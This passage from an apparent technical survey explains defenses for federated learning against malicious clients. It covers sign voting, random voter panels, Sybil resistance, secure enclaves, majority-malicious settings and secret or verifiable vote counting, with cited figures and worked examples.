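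On CIFAR-10, removing the weights lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1) from 0.82 to 0.02 under an attack that pushes the gradient in exactly the opposite direction to the honest average. Under two of the other attacks, removing the weights raised the score slightly.

The formula also suggests that attackers can get around the weights by lying about slightly less than half of the parameters. Since concordance only requires two clients to agree on most signs, these attackers can still be concordant with every honest client and keep full weight. They then have as much influence on the parameters they lie about as in an unweighted vote. The server must also compare every pair of clients, which takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of them.

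### Random bits that preserve size

A sign vote ignores size, so in the earlier example nine clients at −1 outvote one at 50. Lan, Xiao and Zhang (2025), in *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, avoid this by making the bit random. In their method, PRoBit+, a client whose value for a parameter is δ sends plus with probability

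(b + δ)/(2b),

where b is at least as large as any client's value. If N of n clients send plus, the server estimates the average as b(2N − n)/n.

With b = 50, the client at 50 always sends plus, and each client at −1 sends plus 49% of the time. The expected number of pluses is 1 + 9 × 0.49 = 5.41, and the expected number of minuses is 4.59, so the expected estimate is 50 × (5.41 − 4.59)/10 = 4.1, which is the true average. But with ten clients, the estimate from a single round has a standard deviation of about 15, and reducing it to 1 would take about 2,250 clients in the same proportions.

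Randomness also lowers the number of attackers the method can tolerate. A malicious share α of the clients can shift the expected estimate by at most 2αb, however large the values they want to send. If the attackers always send minus, they reverse the sign of a positive honest average θ once α/(1 − α) exceeds θ/b. In the example, 7.6% of the clients are enough to do this, but majority voting gets the sign wrong even without attackers. A larger b protects privacy by hiding each client's value better, but it also gives attackers more influence.

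Lan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, each with images from six of the ten classes. The table gives the final accuracy with 10% malicious clients. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, needs full numbers instead of single bits.

| Attack | PRoBit+ | signSGD majority | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 57.7% | 10.5% | 63.1% |
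| Reversed and enlarged updates | 51.1% | 15.7% | 64.2% |
| Updates that cancel the honest ones | 49.0% | 19.9% | 64.0% |
| Copies of one honest client's update | 56.7% | 10.7% | 63.9% |

Majority voting did little better than guessing, but it also failed to converge without attackers, so uneven data explains these figures more than the attacks do. Its step size, which was fixed at 0.01, may also have contributed. On the simpler Fashion-MNIST dataset of clothing images, the two one-bit methods were within two percentage points of each other under three of the four attacks. PRoBit+ was eight points better under the fourth, in which attackers copied an honest client.

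PRoBit+ can also adjust b during training, using another vote. Each client sends one bit to report whether its error has gone up or down, and the server raises b by 1% or lowers it by 2% according to the majority. This sped up training when all clients were honest. In the tests with attackers, Lan and colleagues kept b fixed so that malicious clients could not manipulate it, so they did not test how well the adjustable version withstands false reports about the error.

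## Who may vote, and who may see the votes

All the limits so far depend on the fraction of malicious clients among those whose votes the server counts. That fraction can be higher than the fraction among all clients, either because the server happens to select many malicious voters or because one attacker has registered many clients.

### Drawing voters at random

In a large network, the server usually asks only a few clients to vote. Suppose M of N registered clients are malicious and the server draws n voters at random. The number X of malicious voters then follows the hypergeometric distribution,

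P(X = x) = C(M, x) · C(N − M, n − x) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. For 10 voters drawn from 1,000 clients, 300 of them malicious, adding up the terms from x = 6 to x = 10 gives 4.7%. Malicious clients therefore have an outright majority in about one round in 20, although they make up only 30% of the network. If a tie lets a model in, five malicious voters are enough to get a poisoned model accepted, and the server draws at least that many 15% of the time.

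A larger panel brings the malicious share of voters closer to 30%. The last column below matters most when a single accepted model can plant a backdoor.

| Voters drawn | Malicious majority in a given round | In at least one of 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% | almost certain |
| 20 | 1.6% | almost certain |
| 50 | 0.07% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 0.1% |

Honest mistakes make larger panels necessary. If honest clients are 90% accurate, majority voting withstands only up to 44.4% malicious voters, or 22 of 50. A panel of 50 has more than 22 malicious voters in 1% of rounds, about 15 times as often as it has a malicious majority.

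Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a simple formula for a sufficient panel size. They study rules that combine full model updates, but the problem of drawing clients is the same. To avoid a malicious majority in all of T rounds with probability P, it is enough to draw

n ≥ ln(4T/(1 − P))/D + 2, where D = −½ ln(4α(1 − α)),

and α is the malicious share of all clients. For 500 rounds and P = 99%, this gives 26 clients at α = 10%, 57 at 20% and 143 at 30%. The formula is cautious, since the table shows that 100 are enough in the last case. It does not depend on the size of the network, so a million phones need no larger a panel than a thousand. But it grows quickly as α approaches one half, to about 2,400 clients at 45%.

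Allouah and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten characters for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round.

A server that draws new voters every round runs a small risk of a bad draw each time. If it keeps the same panel, it runs that risk only once, but a bad draw then affects every round. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) has no central server and uses small, fixed committees of clients to count secret votes. The committees are large enough that the chance of a bad draw is about one in a trillion. The clients agree on a random seed before the draw, so no one can choose the committees.

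### One attacker with many clients

Random drawing doesn't help if the attacker can increase M at will. In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers many clients under different names. In *LiD-FL*, Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024) cite such attacks as a reason not to rely on an honest majority.

The limit for majority voting implies that a vote with H honest clients of accuracy p withstands fewer than (2p − 1)H malicious clients. If there are 1,000 honest clients with 90% accuracy, an attacker can defeat the vote with 800 fake clients.

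A group of hospitals can prevent this by checking each institution and giving it one signing key. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* describes group signatures, which prove that a signer is a member without revealing which one. A suitable version also shows when the same member signs twice in one round, so each hospital can vote anonymously but only once per round. The key issuer must ensure that no hospital gets two keys. An attacker who breaks into several real hospitals, for example through software they share, could still cast votes with valid signatures.

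Phone networks are harder to protect. The operator can require an account, a phone number or a genuine device for each client, which makes fake clients more expensive, but none of these checks shows that two phones have different owners. Chen and colleagues doubt that attackers could control a large share of a phone network, but this is much less reassuring where registering another client costs almost nothing.

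### What secure hardware guarantees

CrowdGuard runs its tests inside secure enclaves. Before the server sends any models, it verifies that each client's enclave contains the agreed code. The clients verify the server's enclave in the same way, because a dishonest server could send them fake models to test and use the answers to learn about their data.

These checks show that the voting code ran unaltered, but a client can still give it false data. A malicious hospital, for example, could load blank images. Clean and poisoned models may behave alike on these images, so the unaltered code might accept both. Rieger and colleagues therefore claim only that enclaves keep the models confidential.

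The hardware may still make some attacks harder. A client that wants to vote honestly on 19 models and lie about one has to find images that make the unaltered code produce exactly those votes. Rieger and colleagues rely on the server's clustering, not on this obstacle, to deal with false votes.

A client took 29.5 seconds on average to test 20 models in an enclave. The design assumes that the hardware is secure, but researchers have extracted data from enclaves like these through side channels, such as variations in timing. Such a leak would expose the clients' models and possibly the votes.

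### When most clients are malicious

Without an honest majority, the server cannot tell from votes alone which clients to believe. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show this with a symmetry argument. If at most half of the clients are honest, the attackers can copy the honest clients' voting pattern but apply it to the items in a different order. The server then receives votes from two groups that look equally consistent, and it needs outside information to choose between them.

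Steinhardt and colleagues get this information by having the server judge a few random items itself. Let h = 1 − α be the honest share of clients. Honest clients broadly agree, so they form a group containing at least a share h of all clients, and there can be at most 1/h separate groups of that size. With 40% honest clients, there are at most two. The server can compare each group's votes with its own judgments and keep the group that matches best.

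Most clients rate only a few items, so two clients may have none in common. The algorithm therefore fills in the table of ratings while keeping its rows as similar to one another as the data allows. It then averages the rows that best fit the server's own ratings.

Suppose the server wants to select the best fraction β of the items and accepts an average quality up to t below that of the ideal selection. With as many items as clients, the method succeeds with 99% probability if each client rates on the order of 1/(βh³t⁴) items and the server rates on the order of log(1/(hβt))/(βt²). Neither number depends on the number of clients. The attackers may collude and may know how honest clients behave, but they cannot adapt to the server's ratings because the server rates last. Honest clients must make independent errors and rank the items roughly as the server would.

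With h = 0.4, β = 0.5 and t = 0.1, these formulas give about 300,000 ratings per client and 800 by the server, ignoring unknown constant factors, so the guarantee is useful only for very large collections. If a round has 20 models and the server can judge models reliably, it might as well judge all 20. Server testing could still help in a small system, because testing one disputed model may reveal which of two groups is lying. But near-honest voters may lie only about a model that the server does not test.

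The server also needs suitable data to judge with, which it rarely has. FLTrust, an earlier defense that Liu and colleagues discuss, has the same limitation because it relies on a small clean dataset on the server. It gives more weight to client updates that point in the same direction as the server's own update.

### Keeping several models

LiD-FL avoids this requirement by returning a list of models, at least one of which should be good. The server keeps q models. In each round, it picks one at random and sends it to a random client for training. It adds the result to the list, and every client votes for the model with the lowest error on its own data. The server then drops the model with the fewest votes.

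If a fraction h of the clients are honest, the list must contain at least 1/h models, rounded down. With 40% honest clients, two are enough. When the server adds another model, the one with the fewest votes gets at most one-third of the votes, so a model that all the honest clients vote for won't be removed. But if only half of the honest clients recognize the good model, it gets 20% of the votes and the attackers can have it removed.

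The convergence theorem limits how often this may happen. If an honest client estimates a model's error accurately with probability p, the theorem requires

h · p^(q+1) > 1/(q + 1).

At h = 0.4, a list of two models allows an honest error rate of up to 5.9% per estimate, and a list of six allows up to 13.7%. But longer lists slow training, because a round is certain to help only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client. This happens in one round in five with two models and one in 15 with six. The theorem also assumes evenly distributed data and a smooth loss function with a single minimum, which rules out most neural networks.

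Liu and colleagues report that the method withstood several attacks on image classifiers, including neural networks, even when most clients were malicious. Longer lists made training more stable and left accuracy about the same.

Here, each client relies on its own data instead of an honest majority. At the end, it tests the listed models on that data and chooses which one to use, so dishonest clients cannot force a bad choice on it. This works against attacks that make a model inaccurate, but it offers little protection against a backdoor, because a backdoored model can have the lowest error on ordinary images.

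### Giving each group its own model

*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) clusters clients by how similar their updates are in direction and size. It averages updates only within each cluster and returns the result only to that cluster's members. The server therefore doesn't need to decide which cluster is honest, and a malicious majority can ruin its own model without affecting the honest clients.

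This method relies on honest updates being more similar to one another than to malicious ones, rather than on an honest majority of clients. It uses several servers, more than half of which must be honest, though a single trusted server would also work. In tests on three image datasets, accuracy averaged about 0.8% below that of training without attacks. Backdoors and other targeted attacks succeeded at most about 5% of the time, even when tailored to the defense.

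A malicious client can still enter the honest cluster by behaving almost honestly. To protect against a client that does this to spy on the others' updates, Wang and colleagues add random noise to the averages. They also warn that clustering errors are more frequent when clients send only the signs of their gradients, because this omits the gradients' size. If data is very uneven, honest clients may split into several clusters, each training on less data.

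### Counting votes without seeing them

A client's vote depends on its private data, so the vote can reveal something about that data. A hospital may also not want a rival to know that it rejected the rival's model. Majority and quorum rules need only the number of votes on each side, and secure aggregation can compute those totals without revealing individual votes.

One common method hides each vote behind random numbers that cancel out. Suppose clients A, B and C vote 1, 0 and 1, and all arithmetic is modulo 10. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one client adds and the other subtracts:

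| Client | Vote | Secret numbers | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +7, +4 | 2 |
| B | 0 | −7, +5 | 8 |
| C | 1 | −4, −5 | 2 |

The messages add up to 12, which is 2 modulo 10, the correct number of accept votes. The server learns nothing about the individual votes from the individual messages.

Hiding the votes also means a client could cheat by submitting a 5 instead of a 1. The system therefore has to check that every hidden vote b is 0 or 1 without revealing it. Touat and colleagues have a committee compute b(1 − b) on the hidden value. The result is zero only for a valid vote. The committee replaces any invalid vote with 0, so a malicious client can change the count by at most one.

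The total itself can reveal votes, most obviously when the vote is unanimous. *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) therefore reveals only which side won. It expresses the majority as a polynomial, which clients can evaluate on secret shares. These are pieces of a number that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined. For example, if three clients each vote +1 or −1, the total x is −3, −1, 1 or 3, and 2x³ − x modulo 5 is 1 when x is positive and −1 when it is negative.

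The protocol is for votes on gradient signs. Joo and colleagues tested it with 30 clients in six groups of five and a small model of 37,254 parameters. The table shows the total traffic from all clients in one round.

| Method | Traffic |
|---|---|
| Open sign vote | 0.14 MB |
| Secret sign vote | 4.19 MB |
| Open averaging of full numbers | 4.47 MB |
| Averaging under homomorphic encryption (computing on encrypted numbers) | about 286 MB |

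Keeping votes secret thus uses up nearly all the bandwidth that voting on signs saves. The secret vote also needs about 40 MB of preparation traffic per round, plus another 54 MB unless clients generate their random numbers from shared seeds. With 30 clients in a single group, the computation took 0.14 seconds per round, compared with 0.73 seconds for Hi-SAFE, an earlier protocol from the same research team.

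### How secrecy lowers the tolerable malicious share

In protocols based on secret shares, clients hold pieces of other clients' votes, so a malicious client can corrupt the count as well as lie about its own vote. In a test with groups of six, the protocol of Joo and colleagues recovered the correct result when one client sent corrupted shares, but not when two did. An open majority vote among six clients would withstand two liars if the other four voted accurately. Similarly, the rule that Touat and colleagues use tolerates nearly half of the clients being malicious, but their protocol requires that fewer than a quarter are.

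Voting in groups creates another weakness. In *TIERSECAGG*, each group's local server reports the group's majority, and a central server combines the reports. With six groups of five, an attacker who controls three clients in each of four groups, 12 in total, can reverse the result even when all honest clients agree. In a single vote among all 30 clients, the attacker would need to control 16. A local server can also invent its group's result, and the protocol does not detect this. When up to three of ten local servers did this in an experiment, accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points.

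### Why clustering and weighting cost more

Trimming yes-or-no votes requires only their total, as majority voting does. Stacked clustering depends on which clients voted alike, so the system must compare every pair of clients on every model. Comparing two hidden bits a and b means computing a + b − 2ab, which takes one secret multiplication. Twenty clients voting on 20 models require 190 × 20 = 3,800 multiplications, and 1,000 clients voting on 1,000 models require about 500 million. The system must then compare the resulting distances to form clusters.

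*MUDGUARD* gives an idea of the overhead, although it clusters updates instead of votes. Training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with MUDGUARD took 48 seconds and 5,909 MB of traffic per round, compared with 24 seconds and 758 MB for ordinary federated learning. Before Wang and colleagues optimized the cryptography, a MUDGUARD round took 95 seconds and 16,331 MB.

Reliability weights can require less computation if they depend only on how often a client agrees with the published results, since that is a simple sum. But publishing the weights reveals how often each client disagreed with the majority, and keeping them secret takes a multiplication for every vote. CrowdGuard avoids encrypted computation by clustering the votes inside the server's enclave, which requires trusting the hardware.

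Even counting votes can take a lot of traffic if the system has no central server. *GISKARD* finds the median of the clients' values by repeated voting. In each vote, clients answer whether their value is at most some number, and the count determines which half of the range to search next. If 10% of the clients are malicious, finding one median in ten votes takes up to 392 GB of traffic per client in a network of 1,000 clients, and up to 1.99 TB in a network of a million. Touat and colleagues calculated these figures with a cost model based on their code. In the larger network, the busiest clients use almost 90% of their traffic to generate random noise that protects privacy. Traffic per client grows only fivefold when the network grows a thousandfold, but it is still far too high for phones.

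### Checking the server's count

Clients may also want proof that the server counted correctly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* provides this for a rule that filters and averages model updates. Each client posts commitments, which fix its numbers without revealing them, to a board whose entries no one can delete. The server then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it applied the agreed rule to all the submissions. The proofs reveal neither the updates nor which ones the server rejected.

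The method suits majority voting well, because anyone can add up the commitments to individual votes to get a commitment to the total. The server would only have to open that total, and clients would have to prove that each vote is 0 or 1. It is much harder to prove that medians, Krum or clustering were computed correctly, since they involve sorting or steps that depend on the data.

The filter uses only operations that are easy to prove, and lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on average under attack. An earlier version without this restriction lost 1.8 points, and the median lost 2.8. In a small prototype, creating and checking the proofs took minutes and storing them took hundreds of megabytes, which hospitals could probably manage. The proofs protect clients against miscounting by the server, but the server still sees every update and could spy on them.
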